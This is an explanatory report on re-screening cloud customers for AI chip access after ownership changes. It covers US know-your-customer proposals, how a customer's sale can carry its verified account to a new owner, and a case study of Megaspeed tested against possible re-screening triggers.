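# Ownership changes as triggers for re-screening customers of AI cloud computing

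## What a cloud provider checks when a company signs up

A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who a customer is, who owns it and whether the law restricts serving it. Banks have run these checks for decades, and the US government has proposed them for cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. Re-screening repeats all or part of the check on an existing customer, and a trigger is an event that prompts re-screening outside any fixed schedule. A change of ownership is a natural candidate for a trigger because a company can get a new owner while keeping its name, registration and cloud account. This matters most for AI chips, because US law restricts who may buy the most advanced ones, and a cloud customer can use them without buying them.

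### Renting AI chips

A company that needs AI chips can buy them or rent them. Renting usually takes the form of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer opens an account, chooses the number and type of machines, and receives credentials for reaching them over the internet. The customer then loads its own software and data and pays for what it uses, while the chips stay in the provider's data center. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, part of an online collection of AI laws and policies, contains a similar definition that the US Commerce Department drew up in 2024. Under that definition, the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications but typically not the hardware. The definition covers virtual machines on a shared computer, whole servers reserved for one customer, and free trials. A compute customer, meaning a company or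 person that rents computing power in this way, can run almost any program, unlike a chatbot subscriber, who gets a finished application.

US officials first took an interest in these customers because of hacking. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, described in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) how foreign hackers had used rented American servers for theft and espionage and then moved quickly to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not track customers' identities, which left investigators with little information to request. BIS also raised the newer concern that these hackers could rent enough computing power to train large AI models and use them to assist or automate their attacks.

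Export controls are another reason for these checks. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, recounts how, since October 2022, BIS has progressively tightened its limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced computing. Those limits developed around shipments of goods, but a company can rent a chip without having it shipped. *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), by the law firm Crowell, cited public reports that Chinese companies were training models in American and other foreign data centers on the same chips they could not import. BIS addressed this directly in November 2026 with a rule on remote access, which it presented in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to stop circumvention through data centers in third countries.

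### What the check collects

The provider first records the company's legal name, the country where it is registered and, usually, its number in that country's company register. It then takes an address and payment details, which tie the account to a place and to a bank or card issuer that has probably run its own checks. Next, it asks who the company's beneficial owners are. Finally, it compares the names of the company, its owners and perhaps its directors with government sanctions lists, and records whether any match.

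A beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Definitions often set an ownership threshold of 25 percent but also include anyone who exercises substantial control with a smaller stake or none. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the customer's chain of corporate control. In a hypothetical case, Anna Lindqvist owns all of a Luxembourg holding company, which owns all of the customer, Lindqvist Imaging of Stockholm. She is the beneficial owner, and the holding company is the ultimate parent. If an individual Chinese investor bought the holding company, Lindqvist Imaging would have a new beneficial owner but the same ultimate parent. If a corporation in Shenzhen bought it, both would change.

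Some customers are hard to see through, and compliance staff have names for the common types:

- A shell company is a registered company with little or no business of its own, such as a British Virgin Islands company whose only asset is a bank account.
- A shelf company is one that somebody registers in advance and leaves unused in order to sell it later. An agent might form Northgate 214 Ltd in 2021, file empty accounts for five years and sell it to a buyer who wants a company with a past.
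- A front company acts for a hidden party, often while doing real business, like an animation studio that rents chips in its own name and hands the logins to a military laboratory.

Shell and shelf companies are legal in most places and have ordinary uses; the Luxembourg holding company above may well be a shell. A provider that looks for offices, staff or revenue during its KYC check will notice a shell fairly easily. A shelf company's age can reassure a provider that treats new companies as risky. A front company may pass every test, since its premises, employees and even declared owner can be genuine.

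### The rule proposed in January 2024

Sanctions law already forbids US businesses, including cloud providers, from dealing with people and companies whose property the Treasury Department has blocked. The law does not prescribe a signup procedure, but providers screen names because they have no other practical way to comply. On January 29, 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would prescribe a procedure for cloud providers. When BIS announced the proposal, it compared the rule with the know-your-customer (KYC) duties that already exist in other industries.

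The rule would apply to every US provider of IaaS, including those that only resell another provider's service. Each would have to maintain a written customer identification program suited to its size, products and risks. The program would have to let the provider form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to verify the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners, using documents, other methods or both.

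BIS set out a minimum list of what to collect from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. It covers the customer's name, address, jurisdiction of registration and beneficial owners, the means and source of payment (including any cryptocurrency wallet address), an email address, a telephone number, and the IP addresses used to access or administer the account, with dates and times. The list does not include the result of a sanctions-list check. A provider's program would also need procedures for customers it could not verify, covering when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted use while verification continues, and when to close an existing account. Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify their programs to the Commerce Department every year.

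The proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who either exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of its ownership interests. BIS did not define substantial control further. The 25 percent test is easier to apply, but if five people each own 20 percent, none of them meets it, and someone would count as a beneficial owner only by exercising substantial control.

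How much of this a customer would face depends on nationality. A "U.S. person" includes any entity organized under US law, so a Delaware company qualifies whoever owns it. BIS therefore added a condition that an account would be exempt only if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A Delaware company with an owner in Shanghai would still be covered. A wholly American startup would be exempt from signup, and so would not be subject to the scheme's requirements to keep ownership information current. The exempting provisions contain no step for bringing the account back under the rule if a foreign buyer later acquires the startup. This gap matters because a foreign buyer seeking access to chips would find such a company useful.

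The proposal did include mergers, acquisitions and takeovers in its definition of a "transaction". But the term mattered chiefly for another part of the proposal, under which providers would report foreign persons who transacted with them to train large AI models that could be useful in cyberattacks.

Industry had already commented in 2021, when the Commerce Department asked for early views and received 21 responses. Many commenters supported keeping records across a broad range of services. Most expected substantial costs, and some argued that the rules would be ineffective because malicious actors are savvy enough to avoid identity verification. That last objection is serious where a check relies mainly on what applicants supply about themselves, but less so where the provider compares their answers with independent records. BIS responded to the complaint about cost with an exemption for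 providers that run an approved program for deterring abuse of their services. Crowell also raised a concern about competition, because US allies had not announced a similar burden for their own providers.

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and there is no sign of a final rule since, though the evidence is indirect. AGORA's copy of the proposal, from March 2025, is marked as not yet enacted. In *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg listed rules from the Commerce Department's latest regulatory agenda that were due soon, planned for later, completed or withdrawn. The cloud proposal is not among them, but this proves little because the firm covered only rules that bear on international trade. The nearest entry is a long-term plan for a rule on the risks of "certain transactions involving data centers".

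Part of the proposal has since lost its legal basis. Its requirements for reports on AI training and identity checks by foreign resellers came from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. The customer identification program comes from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. In March 2026 the President extended the national emergency behind that order through *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (Federal Register, 2026). The accompanying message to Congress, in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), marks the 2023 order as revoked but not the 2021 one. The Commerce Department could therefore still finish the identification program, but on this evidence no provider has a legal duty to run one as of December 2026.

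### The chip licensing rule of January 2026

KYC conditions did enter into force on January 15, 2026, for a much smaller group. They are part of a BIS rule on export licenses for chips going to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026). BIS previously applied a presumption of denial to these license applications. It now decides case by case on chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the measure of chip computing power in US export rules) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. To qualify for case-by-case review, the applicant must certify that it meets a series of conditions. Several of them concern the customers of the company receiving the chips, since that company may itself be a cloud provider.

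The applicant must confirm that no military or military-intelligence user, and no party on certain US restricted lists, will get remote access to the chips. It must get a description of the KYC procedures meant to prevent such access from the recipient and submit it to BIS. It must also submit a list of intended remote users that are located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. If the recipient rents the chips out, the applicant must also verify that neither the recipient nor its cloud customers will transfer model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) to users not disclosed in the license, unless BIS has authorized it.

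These requirements apply only to those seeking the favorable review, not to an American provider that rents out chips in Virginia. BIS expected the change to bring in only about 100 more license applications a year. Recipients also largely decide what their KYC procedures contain. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that the procedures should be "rigorous", but the certification requires a description of them without specifying a list of documents or an ownership percentage.

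### A description of one day

Beyond these duties, a provider makes its own commercial decision about what to ask at signup. Commenters told the Commerce Department in 2021 that US providers did not collect a uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. Providers may well be stricter now with a customer who wants thousands of AI chips under a negotiated contract. They may never ask about ownership when a small customer signs up with a credit card.

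Even a thorough check can go out of date when a customer is sold. Suppose that Lindqvist Imaging signs up in March, and the provider completes every check in the 2024 proposal and also screens for sanctions. It verifies the registration, traces the shares through Luxembourg to Anna Lindqvist and finds no match on any sanctions list. In April she sells the holding company. The legal name, registration number and Stockholm address in the provider's file are all still correct, and the company may still pay with the same card. But the beneficial owner on file is now wrong, and the ultimate parent and sanctions result may be too, since the provider never screened the buyer. A license applicant's list of remote users under the January 2026 rule can go out of date in the same way, because a sale can give a user an ultimate parent in China after BIS has received the list.

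## How the sale of a company carries its cloud access to a new owner

When Anna Lindqvist sells her Luxembourg holding company, Lindqvist Imaging is not a party to the deal. In law, a company is a person distinct from its shareholders, a principle called separate legal personality. The company owns its equipment, employs its staff, owes its debts and signs its contracts. The shareholders own only their shares, which usually carry votes and a claim on profits. If they sell every share, the parties to the company's contracts stay the same. Lindqvist Imaging keeps its Swedish registration number, its bank account and its cloud account, including the provider's approval to use a certain number of chips.

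### Share sales and asset sales

Instead of buying a company, a buyer can buy what it owns. In this kind of deal, called an asset sale, the company sells its equipment, contracts and other property, and its shareholders still own it afterwards. Graves, in *Guide to private company sales and acquisitions*, published by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that most acquisitions are share sales. Individual sellers often prefer share sales for tax reasons, and these sales are also less trouble because contracts and licences stay with the company and employees keep the same employer. "From the outside, very little will appear to have changed," Graves writes, and customers and suppliers, a group that includes cloud providers, are usually happy to carry on.

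In an asset sale, each contract has to move from the old company to the buyer, and the other party to the contract often has to agree. The standard customer agreement of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, forbids customers to transfer it without prior written consent, but AWS (2024) consents in advance to most account transfers, on published conditions. The new entity must accept the agreement and immediately replace the payment, billing, tax and contact details. Most of the other conditions protect AWS's commercial position. For example, the account must have no unpaid balance, and any discount that does not apply to the new entity must end before the transfer. The new entity needs prior approval only in special cases, such as accounts linked to AWS's separate GovCloud service or accounts that resell AWS services. An AWS help page refers customers who do not meet the conditions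 to AWS's sales staff.

So an asset sale does not guarantee that anyone at the provider reviews the buyer before it takes over the account. It does put a new company name and tax details into the account, which software can detect. A share sale can leave both unchanged.

The US government makes the same distinction with its own suppliers. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Applicability of novation agreements* (2026), a company that buys a contractor's assets needs the government to recognize it as the contractor's successor. The contractor has to submit the sale agreement, evidence that the buyer can perform the contract and proof that the deal satisfies any security clearance requirements. A stock purchase requires none of this if the contracting party stays legally the same, keeps control of the assets and performs the work. Even then, according to the regulation, a change of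 ownership may raise issues that belong in a formal agreement.

*How Anti-Assignment Workarounds Work (or Not)*, by the American law firm Weil, describes the usual solution when the parties to an asset sale cannot get consent to transfer a contract: the seller remains the contracting party and passes the benefits to the buyer. In a 2018 dispute over payments for oil, an English court held that such an arrangement was not a prohibited assignment. The cloud equivalent would be a seller that keeps its account and lets the buyer use it. The customer's ownership would not change, so a rule that re-screens customers after a change of ownership would not apply. The English case is weak support for the cloud version, since it concerned money owed under a contract and not the use of a service. Weil also calls the arrangement awkward, because the buyer depends on a seller that may lose interest or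 go bankrupt.

### Why a ban on assignment rarely covers a share sale

Under Delaware law, which governs many American companies, a provider's ban on assignment ordinarily does not cover the sale of a customer's shares. The Delaware courts considered a closely related question in *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013). BioVeris, a small American company, held patents and other rights in a technology that Roche used in its diagnostic machines. An earlier agreement, to which Meso Scale was a party, prohibited anyone from assigning certain rights "by operation of law or otherwise" without the other parties' written consent.

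Roche acquired BioVeris in 2007 through a reverse triangular merger. In this kind of deal, the buyer forms a subsidiary that merges into the target company and ceases to exist, leaving the buyer as the target's owner. Meso Scale, which had not consented, argued that the merger amounted to an assignment of BioVeris's rights. The judge rejected the claim without a trial. Delaware's merger statute transfers the rights of a company that disappears in a merger to the company that survives, and BioVeris had survived, so it kept its own rights. The judge also noted that Delaware courts do not treat an ordinary purchase of shares as an assignment, and saw no reason to treat this kind of merger differently, since both only change who owns the company. The judge wrote that Meso Scale could have negotiated for a change-of-control provision but had not.

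The facts resemble the purchase of a cloud customer for its account. The judge found that Roche's only aim was to acquire BioVeris's intellectual property. Within months of the merger, Roche had closed BioVeris's research and development plant and given every employee an exit date, but BioVeris still held the rights. Meso Scale argued that the deal therefore merely assigned those rights to Roche. The argument failed because Delaware courts judge a transaction by the legal form the parties chose, even if another form would have produced the same result and required consent.

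A ban on assignment may not stop a contract from passing to a successor, even when the customer merges into another company and ceases to exist. The Delaware court discussed two earlier cases of this kind. The judges in both found the bans ambiguous and let the contracts pass, partly because the other party had not shown that the merger harmed it. A cloud provider that had unknowingly ended up with a restricted customer would have a stronger case that it was harmed.

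This reasoning has limits. One of the precedents, about a theater lease, holds that a transfer of shares ordinarily does not violate a ban on assignment "in the absence of fraud", so the rule might not protect a buyer who conceals its identity to get around export controls. In *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991), a federal court applying California law reached the opposite conclusion about a reverse triangular merger. Under the California cases behind that decision, the test is whether the change affects the interests the ban is meant to protect. Weil advises that a stock purchase or reverse triangular merger will often avoid an ordinary ban in most states, but that lawyers should check the relevant state's law.

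Delaware law would probably not govern a cloud contract. The AWS agreement applies Washington State law to American customers, sends most of their disputes to arbitration, and would apply Luxembourg law to Lindqvist Imaging. But the agreement's ban on assignment is no broader than the one in *Meso Scale* and does not mention a sale of the customer's shares. A more useful clause for AWS has the customer warrant that no party that owns or controls it is under sanctions or on a list of restricted parties, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List. That warranty would become false if a listed company bought Lindqvist Imaging, but not if an unlisted company in Shenzhen did, even though US chip rules might restrict the new owner. In either case, AWS would first have to learn of the sale.

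A provider can instead include a contract clause that requires notice of, or consent to, a change of control, but some buyers may not comply. Weil observes that when a contract with such a clause is not important enough to delay a deal, the buyer usually proceeds and expects the matter to work itself out afterwards.

### Four forms of takeover

Control of a customer can change in several ways, with different effects on the record the provider made at signup. The table shows which entries become wrong unless the provider updates them, and which remain correct. It assumes a thorough file that includes shareholders and directors, which many providers may not keep.

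| Form of takeover | Entries that become wrong | Entries that remain correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the customer's shares | Direct shareholder; beneficial owner; ultimate parent, unless individuals own the company directly both before and after; sanctions result; often the directors | Legal name; country of registration; registration number; usually the address, payment details and account contacts |
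| Sale of a parent higher up | Beneficial owner; ultimate parent, unless an individual buys the company at the top; sanctions result | Direct shareholder, unless the buyer reorganizes the group; legal name; country of registration; registration number; usually the directors, address, payment details and account contacts |
| Issue of new shares | Shareholders' percentages; usually the beneficial owner; ultimate parent, if a company gains control; sanctions result | Legal name; country of registration; registration number; usually the address, payment details and account contacts; the old owner may keep a smaller stake |
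| Replacement of directors without a sale | Directors; beneficial owner, if somebody new exercises substantial control; sanctions result for the newcomers | Every shareholder and percentage; ultimate parent; legal name; country of registration; registration number; usually the address, payment details and account contacts |

After a sale, the existing sanctions screening result does not cover the new owner or directors. A reverse triangular merger affects the customer's file in the same way as a sale of the customer's shares.

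A sale higher up the ownership chain is easy to overlook because the customer's list of shareholders does not change. Lindqvist Imaging would still truthfully report that a Luxembourg company owns all its shares. The provider would have to ask who owns the Luxembourg company and continue up the chain until it reached a natural person. A buyer acquiring a group with dozens of subsidiaries may not know about the cloud account.

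A company can get a new majority owner without anyone selling shares, because it can issue new ones. Suppose that Lindqvist Imaging has 1,000 shares, all owned by the holding company, and issues 4,000 more to an investor. The investor now owns 80 percent of the 5,000 shares, and the holding company's stake has fallen from 100 percent to 20 percent. An investor who receives *m* new shares in a company with *n* existing ones owns *m*/(*n* + *m*) of the total, which is a majority only if *m* is greater than *n*. Companies often raise money this way, though usually for much smaller stakes. If the provider asks only whether the owner has sold any shares, Anna Lindqvist can truthfully answer no.

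A change of control is even harder for a provider to detect when it happens by replacing the directors. Directors run the company and can decide who administers its cloud account. Shareholders usually appoint them, so an outsider who installs a new board normally has some hold over the shareholders, perhaps through a loan or a private agreement. The test of substantial control that BIS proposed in 2024 would cover such an outsider in principle, but a provider that asks only about stakes of 25 percent or more would have no change to record. The new directors' names may not help much in identifying the outsider either if they are nominees, who hold the position on someone else's behalf.

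The company's name, country of registration and registration number remain correct in all four cases. These are also the easiest entries to confirm in a public company register, so a provider could check them every year for a decade without discovering a sale. Whether the address, payment card and contact details change depends on the new owner. An ordinary acquirer will often bring a new subsidiary under its own finance department, which changes the card. A buyer who wants the account for its history has a reason to leave these details alone. A change in them is therefore worth investigating, but the lack of a change is only weak evidence that the company hasn't been sold.

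### What a restricted buyer gains and what it pays

There is no publicly documented case of anyone buying a cloud customer to inherit its verified account. The possibility is an inference from company law and related cases, and its likelihood depends on what the buyer would get for its money.

A restricted buyer, meaning one barred by law or the provider's policy from opening an account in its own name, would get an account that has already passed the signup check. The account might also have years of paid invoices and no complaints. Cloud providers commonly set quotas on how many machines of each type a customer can run at once, and an established customer may have approval for far more AI chips than a newcomer. It may also have reserved capacity or a negotiated discount. Under AWS's published conditions, transferring an account to another entity can end a discount and requires removing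 AWS's top level of customer support from the account. Those conditions do not apply to a share sale, because the account stays with the same company.

These advantages become more valuable as providers tighten their checks on new customers, and so does re-screening. If anyone with an email address and a credit card can rent the same chips, a buyer has little reason to acquire a company for its account.

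The most obvious cost of getting cloud access this way is the price of the company. BioVeris had revenue of $20.6 million in 2006 and lost $27.9 million. Roche still offered about $600 million for it, 58 percent above its market value, after valuing the intellectual property at about $1.4 billion, according to the Delaware court. A buyer may therefore pay far more than a business is otherwise worth to get a right it holds. But cloud access would not justify such a premium. Patents exclude competitors for years, while a cloud provider can cut a quota or close an account, and the buyer still has to pay rent for the chips. A small startup in financial trouble might be cheap enough, but it would probably not have approval for thousands of chips.

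Buying a company also takes time. Graves describes how the buyer investigates the company's finances and contracts, the two sides negotiate a long agreement, and the seller provides assurances that can run to 40 pages. A buyer who cares only about the cloud account could skip much of this, but would take on the company's debts and legal problems without having examined them. Opening a new account through an existing front company would probably be faster.

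Finally, a purchase involves people who might talk. The sellers know who paid them, or at least who claimed to. Lawyers and accountants may have worked on the deal. In a share sale the staff remain employed by the company, and an engineer who has managed the cloud account for years is likely to notice unfamiliar users running much larger jobs. Confidentiality agreements are normal in company sales, but they would not usually prevent a witness from answering a subpoena. The deal also produces a purchase agreement, a bank transfer, board minutes and, in Britain, filings with the company register and a payment of stamp duty. Investigators could use these records later, but the provider cannot get most of them while the buyer is using the chips.

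On balance, buying a customer makes most sense for someone who needs many chips for months and faces a strict provider, and little sense for a hacker who needs a few machines for a weekend. But a provider has reason to re-screen a customer after a sale even if the buyer isn't trying to evade screening. A Chinese company might buy a European animation studio for its films and acquire its cloud account as part of the sale. The provider would then have a customer whose new owner it had never checked.

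### Evidence from the shelf-company trade

The trade in shelf companies shows that some buyers will pay for a company's past. An agent can register a new company cheaply in many countries, so someone who pays extra for an old, unused one is buying its registration date or something that comes with it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, studied how people hide behind companies. Their report *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) defines shelf companies to include dormant companies with an established customer relationship, for example with a bank. A company sold with its cloud account is similar, except that the relationship is with a cloud provider.

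FATF and the Egmont Group drew on 106 case studies from their members. A large majority involved nominee directors or shareholders, often informal ones such as relatives or business associates. This suggests that the buyer of a shelf company may never appear in its records. But the members submitted these cases because someone had concealed ownership, so the cases cannot be used to estimate what proportion of shelf companies end up in criminal hands. The finding about nominees also does not establish how often the hidden owner had bought the company from someone else, because it concerns only who appears on paper.

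The legal mechanism is the same for cloud accounts as for bank accounts, but a dormant company's cloud account is probably less useful to a buyer. A dormant company with an open bank account may be able to receive a large payment on the day it is sold. One with a cloud account has probably used little computing power and probably has no large quota for AI chips. If it asked for a thousand chips, the request would stand out, and a salesperson or engineer would probably have to approve it. Northgate 214 Ltd, the hypothetical shelf company with five years of empty accounts, would give its buyer little except an old registration date.

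A startup that has trained models for two years and is running out of money would be a better purchase than a shelf company, because its usage is real and its owners want to sell. BioVeris is a lawful example of a struggling company whose value lay in its rights, though its buyer was a well-known corporation that acted openly. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that has changed hands, is closer in subject matter, but it bought chips and was not a cloud customer acquired for its account. The shelf-company evidence therefore applies most directly to providers that treat an old registration date as a sign that a company is trustworthy. Those providers would learn more by asking how long the current owners have controlled the company.

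## The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented out access to them. In 2023 it changed its name, owner and managing director, and for 2024 it reported assets of about $3 billion. The US and Singapore are both investigating it. Reporters have examined its corporate filings closely, and their findings can be used to test what a supplier would have learned by re-screening the company at each change, although Megaspeed was not a cloud customer bought to gain its cloud account.

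### How the company changed hands

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters article that draws on the company's business filings. Its parent was 7Road, a mid-sized game company in Shenzhen, according to 박's *메가스피드 "앨리스 황과 현재 무관…우린 합법 사업 하고 있어"* (2026), a Korean article citing the Associated Press. Tatlow and Feng's *Megaspeed's megafast money* (2026) puts the subsidiary's 2022 assets at $75, a figure that Hong Kong media took from Singapore government records.

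The company took the name Megaspeed International in March 2023. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le, became a director and its managing director that month and held both posts until November (Koh, 2026, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*). According to the Korean article, Huang also took over ownership in March.

The filings list a different owner, Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023. Both accounts can be true if Huang held the shares first and Swiftdata acquired them later, though it is unclear when, from whom, or at what price Swiftdata bought them. Tan Yong Peng, a Singapore citizen, became a director of Swiftdata on October 31 and of Megaspeed within two weeks. The filings list only Tan and a company secretary as officers of either company.

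The people and addresses in these records were hard to trace. In *The Megaspeed Mystery*, Cheong and Lim (2025) could not establish the whereabouts of the director, whose name they spell Tan Yong Pong, in October 2025. The address of an investment firm he owns led them to a co-working space, where a receptionist had no record of the firm. Swiftdata's registered office is a unit that an interior design firm has used for four years, according to AsiaOne's *Owner of Megaspeed* (2026). Filings for Megaspeed's US and Australian affiliates, which date from 2024, list one 29-year-old as the only officer and a shop in a town in Victoria as his home, according to EconoTimes' *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang’s Home Address* (2026). Small companies often register at an address where they do no business, and none of this proves that anyone was hiding, but it is odd for a group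 with $3 billion in assets.

The change of owner in March 2023 may also have been smaller than it looked. According to Zhou's *Alice Huang's Rise* (2026), Huang started out at Hexi Investment, a Shanghai private equity firm founded by Kang Wei, and 7Road was part of a chain of companies whose deals kept involving the same investors. The headline of Caixin's *康伟与黄乐的算力帝国崩塌 鸠占鹊巢后前景几何* (2026) refers to the collapse of Kang and Huang's "computing empire". If these accounts are right, 7Road may have passed its subsidiary to someone in its own circle. But the US and Singaporean governments did not mention Kang in their statements on the case, and shared investors are weak evidence of who controlled a particular company.

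### The money and the chips

For 2023, Megaspeed reported $33 million in assets, no revenue and a loss of $21,283. For 2024, it reported $3 billion in assets, $294 million in revenue and an after-tax loss of $20 million. The cash-flow figures in the Reuters article are hard to reconcile with that growth. Financing brought in $10 million in 2023, and only $844,555 went to investing activities in 2024. A company that pays cash for servers would normally record the spending as investment, so Megaspeed probably acquired most of the new assets some other way, perhaps on credit from suppliers or under leases, unless it booked them as something other than equipment. A reviewer would want to know who extended so much credit to a business with no trading history.

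On its website, Megaspeed calls itself an Nvidia cloud partner and offers access to Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and HGX H100 systems. The US and Singaporean statements give no total for its chip purchases. TBPN Digest's *Singaporean firm Mega Speed scrutinized by US officials* (2025), a brief second-hand summary, reported that Megaspeed had allegedly diverted nearly $2 billion worth of chips to Chinese companies through a Malaysian subsidiary. A purchase of that size would fit the 2024 balance sheet, but it would not show where the chips ended up, which is in dispute.

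### The investigations

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement it issued with the Department of Justice (2026) on November 17, 2026. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents working with Singaporean law enforcement checked Megaspeed in person and interviewed Huang, whom the departments describe as its CEO.

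The two departments gave no reason for Nvidia's decision to stop selling and did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. The order of events suggests that the request for records prompted the decision, but Nvidia could have reached it through its own review. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, and Commerce paused its inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). EconoTimes found no report of charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of November 11. In their joint statement, the departments promised to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

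Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police are investigating whether companies lied in Singapore. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the investigation began in February 2025 and concerns suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police needed records from abroad to learn whether they had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the buyers' declarations. The ministry complained that Supermicro, an American server supplier, had given only limited cooperation and that repeated requests to US authorities had produced little.

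In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of any offense by Huang relating to the declarations. But they assessed that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information "to downplay her role in Megaspeed". They issued her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. Their investigation of the company and six other people continues.

On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Suppliers need a license to sell these companies anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The other companies include Swiftdata and, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba that has business ties to Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed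 Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but did not state that any diversion had occurred.

*Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. The company says its business is lawful and that the press claims against it lack verifiable evidence. It has hired outside lawyers and promised a thorough internal investigation. It also says Huang left on August 30, 2025, and has had no role since.

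No authority has announced a finding that Megaspeed diverted chips. The best-supported fact relevant to re-screening is that the filings show Huang giving up her directorship in November 2023, yet US officials, Singaporean officials and Megaspeed itself all place her at the company in the summer of 2025. The Singaporean ministry called her "one of the key controllers", which does not necessarily mean she owned shares.

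### Testing the triggers

Suppose a cloud provider had opened an account for 7Road International in 2022 and had set re-screening triggers for changes in a customer's name, owners or directors, and for sharp changes in its business or size. The table lists the main events and whether each would have started a re-screening.

| Date | Event | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The company registers as 7Road International | None; the account does not exist yet |
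| 2022 | Assets of $75 | None; the provider does its signup check |
| March 2023 | New name; Huang becomes managing director and reportedly the owner | Name, director and owner |
| October–November 2023 | Swiftdata registers; Tan becomes a director of Megaspeed; Huang steps down | Director; also owner, once Swiftdata holds the shares |
| End of 2023 | Assets of $33 million and no revenue | Business, when the accounts appear |
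| 2024 | Assets reach $3 billion and revenue $294 million; the US inquiry begins | Business |
| February–June 2025 | Singapore starts investigating; Nvidia stops selling; BIS checks the company in person | None, unless the provider hears of it |
| August 30, 2025 | Huang leaves, according to the company | None; she had already left the board on paper |
| October 2025 | Singapore police confirm their investigation | None of these four; a news alert would catch it |
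| November 23, 2026 | BIS files the Entity List rule | None of these four; ordinary list screening would catch it |

The changes of name, owner and director would have triggered re-screening in 2023, before the US inquiry began. Without asking the customer, a provider could have found the new name and officers, and later the new parent, in Singapore's public filings. It could not have looked up who controlled the company, because Singapore keeps its register of companies' controllers closed to the public.

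Re-screening Megaspeed might well have reassured a provider. When Megaspeed signed up in 2022, its parent was a Chinese company in Shenzhen, which matters under US chip rules. By the end of 2023 it had a Singaporean director, and its direct parent was or would soon be Swiftdata, a Singaporean company. A provider that graded customers by their owners' country would have moved Megaspeed into a safer category just as its ownership became harder to understand. The new parent's age was a better clue, since Swiftdata was weeks old in November 2023 and had no business history to examine.

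The director trigger would also have misled the provider. In November 2023 the provider would have recorded that Huang was no longer a director, 19 months before BIS agents interviewed her as CEO. The substantial-control test that BIS proposed is meant for people in this position. But a provider usually applies such a test by asking the customer, and even Singapore's police, who can impound a passport, concluded that Huang had given them inaccurate answers on this subject. The provider might have done better by noting who negotiated the contracts and came to the meetings.

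Megaspeed's growth would have been the strongest warning, although it has nothing to do with a change of owner. Public accounts come out only after the year they describe, so nobody could have read the $3 billion figure in a filing until 2025, after the US inquiry had begun. A provider or chip supplier sees its customer's orders much sooner. The 2023 accounts, which showed $33 million in assets and no revenue, might have prompted questions during 2024.

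Even so, these reviews would probably have raised questions without leading a provider to close the account. Megaspeed and Swiftdata were not on any US restricted list until November 2026, more than three and a half years after the first change of owner. Evidence that Megaspeed served Chinese companies remotely would not have been decisive either, since that business was generally lawful until BIS issued its remote-access rule that same month. The signs also look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Many honest startups change their name, add a holding company as parent, appoint a local director and grow quickly, and a provider that dropped all of them would lose substantial business.

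The hypothetical also makes ownership triggers look more useful than they probably would have been. A subsidiary with $75 in assets had little reason to rent AI chips, and the accounts suggest that Megaspeed acquired most of its hardware in 2024. Its real suppliers therefore probably first dealt with it after the 2023 changes. They would have had to discover the new name and owner at signup, and no later ownership change is on record that would have triggered a re-screening. The 2023 buyer got little beyond a 2015 registration date, and there is no evidence that the date helped Megaspeed buy chips.

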